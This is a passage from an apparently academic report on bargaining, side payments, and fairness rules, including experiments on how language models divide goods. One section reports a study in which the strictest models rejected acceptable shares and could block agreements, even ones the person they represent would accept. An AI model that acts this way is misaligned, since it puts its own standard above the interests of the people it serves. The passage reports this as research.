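If courts cannot force agents to follow a joint strategy but can enforce promises of payment, the agents may be able to pay each other to cooperate. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other agent gets −3. Suppose they sign a contract requiring anyone who defects to pay the other 1.5. An agent whose partner cooperates now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. An agent whose partner defects gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, so both cooperate.

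But agents choose their promises with their own interests in mind. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let two players make binding offers to pay each other depending on what they do, and then play the game. Jackson and Wilkie found that the result can be inefficient even when the players have full information and contracts cost nothing. In some games, an efficient equilibrium exists without payments but disappears when players can offer them.

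In one of their examples, two people can help pay for a public good. If both contribute, they get 2 each. If neither does, they get 0. If only one does, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows how an efficient agreement can break down in a variant where people may also refuse payments. Suppose both have made promises that would lead them to contribute and get 2 each. The first person could instead refuse all payments from the second, and promise her 1.5 if she contributes and he doesn't. Whatever she does, he then does better by not contributing. Knowing this, she contributes, because that gives her −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. He gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

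A promise can even be useful because the person making it will never have to pay, as in Geffner and colleagues' example using another version of chicken.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total is highest, at 3, when only player 1 swerves. But suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 twenty if that happens. Player 1 would then get −19 by swerving while player 2 goes straight, which is worse than crashing. Player 1 will therefore go straight whatever happens, and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 never has to pay and gets 2 instead of 1, while player 2 gets 0 instead of 2.

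Payments can also produce the highest total and still leave the player who receives them worse off. In another of their examples, both players get 0 if they both choose action A, and both get −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Player 2 always does better with A, so without payments both choose A. Both choosing B would give a total of 7, and player 1 could easily pay for player 2's loss. But if player 2 expects player 1 to choose B, player 2 would get −2 by choosing A, so player 1 needs to promise only enough to raise player 2's payoff from −3 to −2. Player 1 ends up with 9 and player 2 with −2, whereas player 2 would have got 0 without payments.

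These failures have led researchers to look for better rules about who may offer what and when. Yamada makes the promises depend on each other, so that they lapse if anyone rejects a payment. Every efficient joint strategy that leaves each agent at least as well off as in some equilibrium of the original game can then be an equilibrium. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who make offers in turn can reach some efficient outcomes that they could not reach by making offers at the same time.

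Christoffersen and colleagues avoid competing offers by letting only one agent propose a contract, which any other agent can veto. They prove that if the agent can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, and everyone can observe the whole game, every equilibrium has the highest total utility. Their learning programs also did well in most of the simulations. In one simulation, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, but cleaning earns nothing in itself. Programs that learned separately neglected the river, but with contracts the apple eaters could pay the cleaners.

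The theorem implies that the proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept, and so keeps the whole gain. Nobody is worse off than without a contract, but only the proposer is better off. Letting several agents make proposals, which might seem fairer, may make the result inefficient, because an agent can use its own contract to improve what it will get if it rejects someone else's.

Geffner and colleagues later found a way to let everyone make offers. The players commit to payments in small steps, continuing only while they all agree. In the example with actions A and B, player 1 promises player 2 one more unit in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs for B from (10, −3) to (4, 3). If either player departs from the plan, the promises stop and both choose A. No single promise is large enough to prevent them from choosing A, so neither can exploit the other partway through.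 In most games, this method can support any division of the highest total payoff that gives every player more than the original equilibrium does.

The players still have to agree on which of these divisions to aim for, and the method can fail if the original equilibrium is fragile. In one game, both players get 5 in the original equilibrium and could get 6 each by cooperating. But player 1 is indifferent between two actions in that equilibrium, so even a tiny promise can destroy it. Player 1 can make that promise, end the negotiation, and force an outcome in which player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets only 2.

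## Rules that weigh the total against fair shares

Agents who can divide a gain in many ways still have to choose one. If they can't pay each other, they may have to give up part of the total to get a division that each of them accepts. The rules below differ on how much of the total the agents should give up. In the running example, most of the rules rule out A, but they differ on B and C.

By drawing lots between laws, agents can get any weighted average of the laws' payoffs in expectation. For each point agent 1 gains, agent 2 loses half a point in moving from C toward B and three quarters of a point in moving from B toward A.

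### Maximin and leximin

Maximin ranks outcomes by the lowest payoff,

min(u₁, …, uₙ).

Maximin selects C, where the lowest payoff is 4, and no lottery does better. But it considers only the worst-off agent's payoff, so it ranks (4, 4, 9) and (4, 8, 8) equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest payoffs, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it ranks (4, 8, 8) higher. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, note that leximin takes account of all disadvantaged agents but requires solving a series of problems instead of one.

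The main axiom comes from the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose two agents disagree about two outcomes, the choice makes no difference to anyone else, and the same agent is worse off in both. Hammond's condition ranks the outcome that agent prefers higher, however little it gains and however much the other loses. To see how this selects C, imagine an outcome (4, 3.5). Agent 2 has less than agent 1 both there and in B, and prefers it to B, so it is better than B. C is better still, because it gives agent 2 more and agent 1 the same. The same two steps show that C is better than A. If we also require strong Pareto, equal treatment of agents, and Arrow's condition that only the utilities in two outcomes can affect their ranking, we get leximin.

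Most people who reject the rule object to the words "however much". If the only alternative to B were (3.1, 3.1), leximin would favor it, even though agent 1 would lose 2.9 points and agent 2 would gain only 0.1. Rawls replied that he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, where he didn't expect such lopsided choices to arise. He may be right about institutions, but his reply doesn't help anyone who wants a rule for games in general, since a payoff table can contain any numbers.

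### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over the no-law payoffs,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among outcomes that leave neither worse off than no law. This excludes A. B scores 5 × 2 = 10 and C scores 3 × 3 = 9, so B wins. With lotteries, the agents do best by choosing B with probability 3/4 and C otherwise. Their expected payoffs are then (5.5, 3.25), and the product is 4.5 × 2.25 = 10.125.

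Changing an agent's unit does not change how products rank outcomes. If we triple agent 2's payoffs, for example, B still ranks above C, with a score of 30 to C's 27. Moving the zero point makes no difference either, because the no-law payoff moves with it and the gains stay the same.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lists the four axioms behind the rule. The solution must be Pareto efficient. It must treat the agents alike if the problem does. It must not depend on the units or zero points of their scales. And removing options that the agents would not have chosen must not change it, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The running example shows how these lead to the product:

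1. Measure each agent's gain as a multiple of its gain at (5.5, 3.25), so that this point becomes (1, 1).
2. In these units, B is (1.11, 0.89), C is (0.67, 1.33) and A is (2, −0.44). None of them has a total above 2, so no lottery does either.
3. Imagine a larger problem in which the agents can have any gains that add up to 2 or less. It treats both agents alike, so the solution must be (1, 1).
4. Now remove the options that we added. The agents can still have (1, 1), so it must still be the solution.

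The proof works for any problem in which agents can draw lots. If some option had a total above 2 in these units, moving slightly toward it from (1, 1) would raise the product, so (1, 1) would not have been the best point.

Engineers who use this rule to share network capacity call it proportional fairness, because in any move away from the outcome it picks, the percentage gains never total more than the percentage losses. For instance, moving from (5.5, 3.25) to B raises agent 1's gain by 11% and lowers agent 2's by 11%.

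Chen and Hooker point out that the axiomatic argument depends on the strong assumption that we cannot compare the agents' utilities. If we can, the rule ignores that information. It also gives less to cautious people. Suppose two people divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. The first person's utility is the amount received, and the second's is its square root. The rule maximizes the product of their utilities, which gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33. This is plausible as a forecast, since someone who fears a breakdown in the talks will settle for less, but it is much harder to defend as a fair division unless fairness means only what rational bargainers would accept.

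### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's rule can also leave an agent with less when that agent's opportunities improve. Suppose two agents get nothing without a law, and can choose (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or draw lots among them. Nash's rule selects (75, 75). Now add the option (100, 70). For every payoff that agent 1 might receive, agent 2 can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. But the product of their payoffs is highest at (100, 70), so agent 2 drops from 75 to 70.

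In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom that rules this out. Their solution is the efficient point at which each agent gets the same fraction of its best attainable gain,

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂),

where mᵢ is the most that agent i can get without pushing the other below its no-law payoff. With the new option, both agents get about 76.9.

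In the running example, agent 1 can get 8.67 from the earlier lottery between A and B, and agent 2 can get 4 from C. Their best gains are therefore 7.67 and 3. With lotteries, the rule selects (6.04, 2.97), which is almost exactly B and gives each agent about 66% of its best gain. Without lotteries, the rule selects B, where the less satisfied agent gets two thirds of its best gain, compared with three fifths under C.

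Chen and Hooker observe that the rule tends to favor agents with greater opportunities. The agents choose A only about once in a hundred draws, yet without A the solution would be (5.09, 3.45), which gives agent 1 almost a full point less. The rule also violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. If agent 1 gave agent 2 one point under B, agent 1's fraction would fall from 65% to 52%, so the rule would count the transfer as a loss even though it makes the payoffs more equal.

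*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (Nakamura, 2025) defends this tendency for cases where people are responsible for what they could achieve. Suppose Ann and Bob must divide some capital, and Ann would produce much more with it. If she is more productive because of inborn talent or rich parents, Bob should get extra capital to make up for his disadvantage. But if they had the same talent and schooling and Ann worked harder, a fair division should reflect her effort. This defense is reasonable when the difference does come from effort, but nothing in the running example suggests that agent 1 earned the opportunity to get 10.

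Nakamura also shows how the rule relates to relative utilitarianism, which adds up similar fractions. A planner divides each agent's gain by its best possible gain, considers a set of possible weights for the agents, and scores each outcome by its lowest weighted sum. If the set contains only equal weights, the planner adds up the fractions, and C beats B by 1.39 to 1.32. If the set contains every possible weighting, only the lowest fraction counts, and B beats C. This more cautious rule gives less equal payoffs here because it equalises fractions of what the agents could have had, and agent 1 could have had much more.

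With three or more agents, equal fractions can be wasteful. Suppose two laws would give (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and having no law would give everyone 0. Tossing a coin to choose between the laws gives (½, ½, 1) on average. Equalising the fractions would mean throwing away half of the third agent's payoff, which would help nobody. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* describes the usual fix, which is to raise the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In this example, that rule keeps (½, ½, 1).

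### Alpha-fairness

A group can also set in advance how much it cares about the distribution. Let gᵢ be agent i's gain over its no-law payoff. Alpha-fairness maximises the sum over all agents of

gᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

or the sum of log gᵢ when α is 1. This is the prioritarian family of powers and logarithms, with gains in place of well-being. When α is 0, the rule adds up the gains. When α is 1, it gives the same ranking as their product. As α grows, it approaches maximin. In lecture notes on network traffic, Virtamo, in *Fairness*, adds that α = 2 minimises a measure of delay, because it adds up the inverses of the data rates.

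For several values of α, the table shows the best lottery in the running example among those that leave both agents at least as well off as they would be with no law.

| α | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.67 | 1 | 9.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 8.75 |
| 2 | 4.73 | 3.64 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 4.28 | 3.86 | 8.14 |
| No limit | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the agents must choose a single law, B beats C until α reaches about 1.5.

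Chen and Hooker object that it is unclear how to interpret α in practice, but it can be read as setting how much more an extra unit counts for an agent with a smaller gain. If one agent's gain is half as large as another's, an extra unit for that agent counts 2^α times as much, which is twice as much when α is 1 and four times when α is 2. A group can ask its members which ratio seems right, but their answer makes sense only if the gains are in comparable units. At α = 2, for example, C beats B in the original units, but B beats C if we triple agent 2's payoffs. Only α = 1 gives a ranking that does not depend on the units used for each agent.

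Some other rules in Chen and Hooker's survey use a threshold, Δ, which is the gap between payoffs that the group considers tolerable. With two agents, one such rule scores an outcome by its total if the payoffs differ by more than Δ, and otherwise by twice the lower payoff, plus Δ. Because Δ is in the same units as the payoffs, it is easier to discuss than an exponent. In the running example, however, the rule picks A when Δ is below 2 and C when Δ is above 2, and never picks the compromise between them.

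### Garrabrant's case for the product

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that maximizing the product of people's utilities should be the default when we don't know how to compare them. Unlike the product, the sum and maximin both depend on the units we choose for each person's utility. The sum also needs weights, and maximin also needs zero points, but Garrabrant thinks we have some idea how to choose those and very little idea how to choose units. If we choose units poorly, maximizing the sum can give everything to a utility monster, and maximin can devote nearly everything to a person whose utility never rises above a billionth.

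The product's choice doesn't depend on the units we use for each agent's utility. Once we have weights and zero points, we can always find units in which the sum and maximin both allow that choice. In the running example, the proof of Nash's theorem uses such units. They rescale (5.5, 3.25) to (1, 1), and no option then has a higher total or a higher minimum. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who are equally unsure about units could therefore both agree to the product's choice. This compromise is attractive, but we chose the units to fit the answer, so someone with independent evidence about how much each agent gains has no reason to use them.

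*unpacking geometric rationality* explains that Garrabrant's agents agree on a policy, which assigns a probability to each action, and that a mixture of actions can have a higher product than any single action. In the running example, one mixture has a product of 10.125, compared with 10 for B and 9 for C. As we saw with Harsanyi's theorem, a ranking like this violates independence.

Garrabrant accepts this and defends it with the example of a married couple deciding where to live. Suppose their payoffs are as follows.

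| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets a job in California, in which case he and Alice will move there. If their fallback is Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 2.4 and Bob's is 8.2, with a product of 19.7. If it is Boston, the expected utilities are 2 and 8.6, with a product of 17.2. So they choose Atlanta as their fallback, although they would choose Boston if California were not a possibility. This seems fair, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants most, and Alice gets her way if he doesn't.

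If Bob doesn't get the job and they recalculate, Boston wins by 6 to 4, and they abandon the plan. Garrabrant's answer is to keep to the plan and take into account the chance Bob had. That is consistent, but the product then works only for people who choose a plan once and stick to it. A couple who maximised a weighted sum would never want to change their plan in this way. They might also do better to move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice, if he could offer something she valued enough.

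The product depends on the baseline too. *unpacking geometric rationality* notes that multiplying the utilities themselves amounts to assuming that everyone gets 0 without an agreement. Under that assumption, B is the best choice in the running example, and no lottery improves on it. If agent 2's no-law payoff were 2 instead of 1, the products would be 5 for B and 6 for C. Garrabrant's argument replaces a dispute about units with one about baselines. The dispute about baselines may be just as hard to settle, since four plausible baselines gave four different splits in the public good game.

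### The price of fairness

A group that is considering one of these rules may want to know how much of the total it would lose. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, begin with air traffic. Researchers have proposed schedules that could cut the cost of delays dramatically, but the industry has not adopted most of them, apparently because some airlines would lose. The price of fairness is

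(highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total.

In the running example with lotteries, the price of fairness is about 10% for Kalai–Smorodinsky, 12.5% for Nash and 20% for maximin. Changing the units of an agent's utility can change these percentages even when the rule still makes the same choice. If we triple agent 2's payoffs, the Nash rule picks the same lottery, but the highest total is now 16, the lottery's total is 15.25, and its price of fairness falls to 4.7%.

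The price of fairness falls to zero if the agents can pay each other, because maximin, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky then all select A with an equal split of the 10 points. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that applying bargaining rules to the original outcomes alone misdescribes the problem, because opportunities to pay are common. When the agents can pay each other, a high price of fairness is a sign that the analysis has left out that option.

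Bertsimas and colleagues prove how large the price can get. They assume that agents can reach any average of the available outcomes, that utilities start at 0, and that every agent could get the same maximum if the group favored it completely. For n agents, the price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the product, and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin.

| Agents | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
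| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers the figure for the product with two agents to 6.7%. The maximin bounds cannot be lower under these assumptions. A small network shows this for three agents. Two cables can each carry one unit of data. The first user needs both cables, and the other two users each need a different one. The total is highest, at 2, when the first user gets nothing. Maximin gives each user half a unit, for a total of 1.5, so its price is 25%. The product gives the first user a third of a unit and the others two thirds each, for a total of about 1.67 and a price of 16.7%. The first user takes up twice as much capacity per unit of data as the others, which affects the division under the product but not under maximin.

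The assumption of equal maximums is harmless if the numbers only express each agent's preferences, because we can rescale them, but it matters if the numbers measure a real quantity. For example, planners measure the benefit of a kidney transplant in years of healthy life, and some patients would gain many more years than others. Suppose all of a divisible resource would be worth 100 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, with smaller amounts worth proportionately less. The product rule splits it equally, for a total of 50.5 out of a possible 100, so the price of fairness is almost half even with two agents. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that the price is highest when one agent has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones.

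Accepting a lower total can prevent envy when people divide a cake. Alice values the chocolate part at 9 and the vanilla part at 1, while George values them at 6 and 4. The total is highest, at 13, when Alice gets all the chocolate and George gets all the vanilla. But George values Alice's piece at 6 and his own at only 4, so he envies her.

| Rule | Alice | George | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
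| Highest total | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Highest product | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 3.8% |
| Maximin | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.7% |

Maximizing the product of their utilities gives George a sixth of the chocolate as well as the vanilla. He now values his piece and Alice's at 5 each, so he no longer envies her, but he would if he got any less chocolate. Maximin gives him a third of the chocolate, and Kalai–Smorodinsky does the same because Alice and George each value the whole cake at 10.

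Maximizing the product of utilities eliminates envy whenever goods can be divided like this and the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts. If George envied Alice, giving him 1% of every part of her piece would lower her utility by 1% and raise his by more than 1%, because he values her piece more than his own. A small enough transfer of this kind would raise the product, so the product was not at its maximum. I find this a better argument for the rule than the general axioms because it shows that the rule prevents a complaint George might actually make, but it applies only to divisible goods.

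### Fairness principles that make everyone worse off

All of these rules judge outcomes by the agents' payoffs and the payoffs that were available. But people also call it fair when punishments fit crimes or when wrongdoers compensate their victims, whatever this does to anyone's well-being. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that giving any weight to such principles must sometimes mean choosing a policy that everyone likes less than another. They exempt principles that concern only the distribution of well-being, so their argument does not apply to maximin or the prioritarian rules.

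Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, explain the argument without much mathematics. They start with a case in which everyone is in the same position, such as drivers who are all equally likely to cause or suffer an accident. If a fairness principle favors one law but another would produce more well-being, every driver is worse off under the first, because they all gain or lose by the same amount.

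The general argument does not need this symmetry:

1. Imagine two legal systems, Fair and Unfair, that give each person the same well-being. In Fair, wrongdoers compensate their victims. In Unfair, they pay fines instead, and victims receive social insurance. If compensation matters in itself, Fair is better.
2. Now suppose that a version of Unfair has slightly lower administrative costs and saves everyone a penny.
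3. If fairness has any real weight, a penny each is not enough to outweigh it, so Fair is still better.
4. But everyone is a penny better off in the cheaper version of Unfair, and so everyone prefers it to Fair.

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replies that a fairness principle can avoid the conflict if people may waive their claims under it. The group finds the fairest option and adopts it unless everyone prefers another. In the example, it would choose the cheaper system, because everyone would waive a claim to compensation for the penny. Fairness still decides between options when people disagree. Chang's rule in effect treats the fair outcome as a baseline, much as Gauthier corrected the no-law payoffs for theft before bargaining began.

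Kaplow and Shavell object that a gain of a billionth of a cent per person would then outweigh any amount of unfairness, and they cannot take seriously a principle that is so easily overridden. Chang answers that the principle is overridden only when nobody wants to insist on it. If even one person would lose from the cheaper system, the tiny saving is no longer enough to justify choosing it.

Their other disagreement is about whether an option that nobody will choose may affect the ranking of the rest. Chang uses an example from Sen, in which a prude and a lewd person have one copy of a racy book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person's first choice is for the prude to read it, and the last is for nobody to. If each is free to choose, the lewd person reads the book. Both would prefer the prude to read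 it, so Chang's rule selects that. But if the lewd person could not read the book, for instance because it was in a foreign language, the prude would have no reason to waive his right to leave it alone, and nobody would read it. So whether it is better for the prude to read the book or for nobody to read it depends on whether the lewd person could read it, which is an option the group won't choose.

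Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd, but it is not obviously so. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has it too, since the mere availability of A raises agent 1's share, and someone who gives up a right in exchange for something has to consider what would happen otherwise. Kaplow and Shavell also ask how anyone should decide which options count as available. People might even spend money to make an option feasible just to influence the choice. This is a serious practical worry, and it applies equally to threats in bargaining.

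In a comment that shares the 2001 article's title, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the result for a single society whose members have fixed preferences. They pointed out that welfarism, as social choice theorists define it, also requires every society to use the same rule. A society could rank policies only by its members' well-being and still let fairness determine how much weight each member gets. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed, but replied that they had a different kind of principle in mind. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime, for example, cares whether it does even if everyone's well-being is the same either way.

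Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, reviews the book in which Kaplow and Shavell developed their case and calls its main argument a tautology. If fairness has value apart from well-being, of course pursuing it will sometimes reduce well-being. Pursuing well-being will likewise sometimes reduce fairness, and neither fact shows which the law should pursue. Kaplow and Shavell also suggest that people value fairness because of social norms and perhaps evolution. Coleman thinks this explanation, if it worked, would undermine their own position too.

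Coleman is right that the theorem cannot prove that only well-being matters. Someone who believes that guilty people deserve to suffer can accept every step of the proof and conclude that it is sometimes right to make everyone worse off. The theorem is more persuasive for agents choosing a law for themselves. If they all prefer another law to the fair one, counting everything they care about, including fairness, none of them has a reason to vote for the fair one.

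## What people and AI agents choose in experiments

In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups to agree on a rule for dividing income before the members knew how they would fare, then paid them according to that rule. Many groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor. In the running example, a floor of 1, each agent's no-law payoff, rules out A and selects B, while a floor above 3 selects C.

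The vote counts against maximin, because the groups did not try to raise the lowest income as far as possible. It may still be consistent with maximising the sum of utilities, because income and utility are different. If people fear poverty, a floor on income may maximise their average utility, and Harsanyi's impartial observer would then choose it too. The members may also have wanted to insure themselves, whatever they thought was fair.

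Other economists asked people to choose between divisions of money. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) found that people cared more about raising payoffs, especially low ones, than about reducing differences. They modelled this concern as

δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (total).

In the running example, A ranks first if δ is below 1/4, B if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and C if it is higher. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) also found that concern for the total, concern for the worst-off and self-interest together explained most choices, and explained them better than a dislike of inequality did. If people give weight to both the total and the lowest payoff, neither the sum nor maximin alone describes their choices well. A formula that fits their choices may still be a poor guide to what they ought to choose.

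### The sum against the product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the sum against the Nash product. They asked American adults to imagine a health department considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would cut medical costs, travel times or waiting times, or add years of life. Participants picked the "best compromise".

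To find cases where the two rules disagree, Moore and colleagues let each group's benefit be 1, 51 or 101, generated the possible combinations, and worked out which proposal had the highest sum and which had the highest product. The rules picked different proposals in 162 of 19,657 cases. One case included these two proposals for reducing the cost of a medical visit, in dollars:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
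|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

With only these three values, the product and the sum disagree only when one option gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third 1. The product favors the first option, and the sum favors the second.

The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants. Three versions included charts, which showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. With charts, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Without charts, 54% matched the product and 17% matched the sum. The answers without charts are less reliable, because when both rules favored the same proposal, participants picked it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

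This is strong evidence that people reject the sum in such cases, but weaker evidence that they favor the product. Maximin also selects the equal proposal, and that proposal would appeal to anyone who simply likes equality. Moore and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons. The product again did better than the sum when benefits could be any number from 1 to 101, and it also did better than maximin and rules that subtract a penalty for inequality from the total. The wording may have helped the product, because someone could believe that the unequal proposal does the most good and still not call it a compromise when one group gets almost nothing.

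The two rules usually agree in practice. When Moore and colleagues applied them to three existing data sets of moral judgments, the rules disagreed in at most 1.5% of cases.

The study also tested GPT-4, then among the most capable large language models, though its results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 too favored the product over the sum. But when the same proposal was best under both rules, it did no better than guessing in three of the four versions, so its preference for the product is weak evidence of how it weighed people's interests.

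### How language models divide goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten problems from an earlier study with human participants, and ran each problem 100 times. They illustrate the possible answers with an example of two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

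| Aim | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Highest minimum | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Highest total | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Equal payoffs require throwing away one of the goods, and both people would be better off under maximin. This illustrates Parfit's levelling-down objection. In the ten test problems, people often chose the division with the smallest gap between payoffs. The models rarely did, unless it also left nobody envying anyone else. When the instructions did not mention fairness, the models tended to maximise the total.

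However, two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently picked the most equal division when they could choose from a list. They may have failed to produce it earlier because they couldn't find it, not because they preferred something else. Inferring a model's values from the divisions it comes up with is therefore risky.

A later study suggests that newer models still tend to favor higher totals. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several leading models put collective welfare ahead of equal shares even when told to be fair. Models followed a particular criterion best when the prompt stated it as a formula and left out the word "fairness", because their answers otherwise also reflected notions of fairness that weren't in the prompt.

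In these studies the models divided goods among others. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) instead made each model one of the recipients. The participant is one of four pirates who have divided ten items of treasure, and learns what each item is worth to them in dollars. The study compared 150 people with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on the same sequences of questions.

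In one version, participants also learned how much each of the other pirates valued their own bundle and the participant's, and could offer to swap bundles with one of them. When a swap was available that would leave neither pirate worse off, people made one less than half the time, while every model did so more than 80% of the time. A substantial share of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

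Han and colleagues take the first result as support for earlier findings that models care about Pareto efficiency and the total. The second result suggests that concern for the total poorly explains how models behave when their own share is at stake. An agent that maximised the total would accept a swap that cost it $5 and gained another pirate $20, but these models behaved more like self-interested traders who are good at spotting deals.

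People's answers depended heavily on the question. They called 73% of their shares acceptable when asked directly, but kept only 31% when offered a swap. GPT-5.6 Terra's figures were 30% and 26%. The most advanced models almost never accepted a share that met only a relaxed standard, such as being free of envy once a single item is removed from another pirate's bundle, while people accepted such shares about half the time. Han and colleagues warn that a model this strict could block an agreement that would leave everyone better off. In this report's terms, it might reject a law that the person it represents would gladly accept.

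Models can also be inconsistent about the principles they state. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small, freely available models different versions of the same dilemmas, some about fairness and efficiency. Even when a model reasoned within one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, up to 78% of comparisons between its answers contained a contradiction. The leading models are far more capable, so this figure may not apply to them.

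### Agents that care about the total

If self-interested agents miss the highest total, designers could try to build agents that care about it. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study "prosocial" agents, which maximise

uᵢ + λW,

where uᵢ is agent i's own payoff, W is the total for the group, and λ sets how much the agent cares about the total. Their theorem says when every agent does better in the joint strategy with the highest total than in any equilibrium among self-interested agents. It has three conditions:

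1. Whatever the others do, the total is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects.
2. Every agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.
3. Whatever the others do, each agent gets more for itself by defecting.

In the proof, the third condition implies that self-interested agents all defect. The first implies that the total is highest when all cooperate, and the second that every agent prefers that outcome. A further result shows that agents will keep cooperating if λ is large enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets 1 if both cooperate, an agent that defects alone gains 2 and lowers the total by 2, so λ must be at least 1.

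The second condition matters more, because it already requires that everyone gain from cooperation. The first ensures that cooperation also has the highest total. In the version of the soldiers' game where a lone deserter gets 5, the first condition fails, because the total is higher when one soldier flees than when both stay. Once λ is above 1/3, it is an equilibrium for one soldier to flee while the other stays and dies. The soldier who stays gets 0, although he would have got 1 if both had been selfish.

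Huang and colleagues also tested five language models in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent chose whether to cooperate and how hard to work. A contract could require cooperation but could not detect low effort. The table shows average scores out of 100 for reaching the highest total.

| | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
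| Unenforced agreement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Selfish agents kept to the enforced contracts but often put in little effort. Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts are not enough and designers must make agents prosocial. The middle column suggests that models may need less help to act prosocially. Without special instructions, they scored nearly 90 after negotiating an agreement, even one that nobody would enforce. But when they could not negotiate, four of the five models behaved as if λ were close to 0.

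The same study used GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish from a shared pond that regrows each month. Across 900 runs, moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the total gain by about 120, kept the fishery going about four months longer and made the shares slightly more equal. Unenforced agreements raised the total gain by only about 30. Enforced contracts did not raise it, partly because the agents set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain and rarely revised them.

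These results show that caring about the total can help a group, but they cannot show that the total is the right aim. Huang and colleagues point out that they chose settings where the outcome with the highest total is also fair and best for each agent. Agents that cared about the worst-off might have done equally well. Even among prosocial agents, a single selfish agent can make the fishery collapse.

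Roemer's Kantian agents, who choose the action they would like everyone to take, are another alternative to selfish agents. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment in which language models shared limited computing resources, some following Kantian instructions and others trying to maximise their own payoffs. The models could reproduce Kantian reasoning to some extent, but the results depended on how the instructions described that reasoning, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better. This fits the difficulty noted earlier with Roemer's theory, that someone has to specify what counts as acting alike.

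### What fairness costs in simulations

Two computer studies measure how much total utility a group gives up for fairness. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) focuses on who gets a say. In a multi-agent bandit, a system repeatedly chooses one of several options, and each choice gives every agent some reward. The paper calls a policy procedurally fair if each of n agents controls 1/n of the probability used to choose an option and puts all of that share on their favorite.

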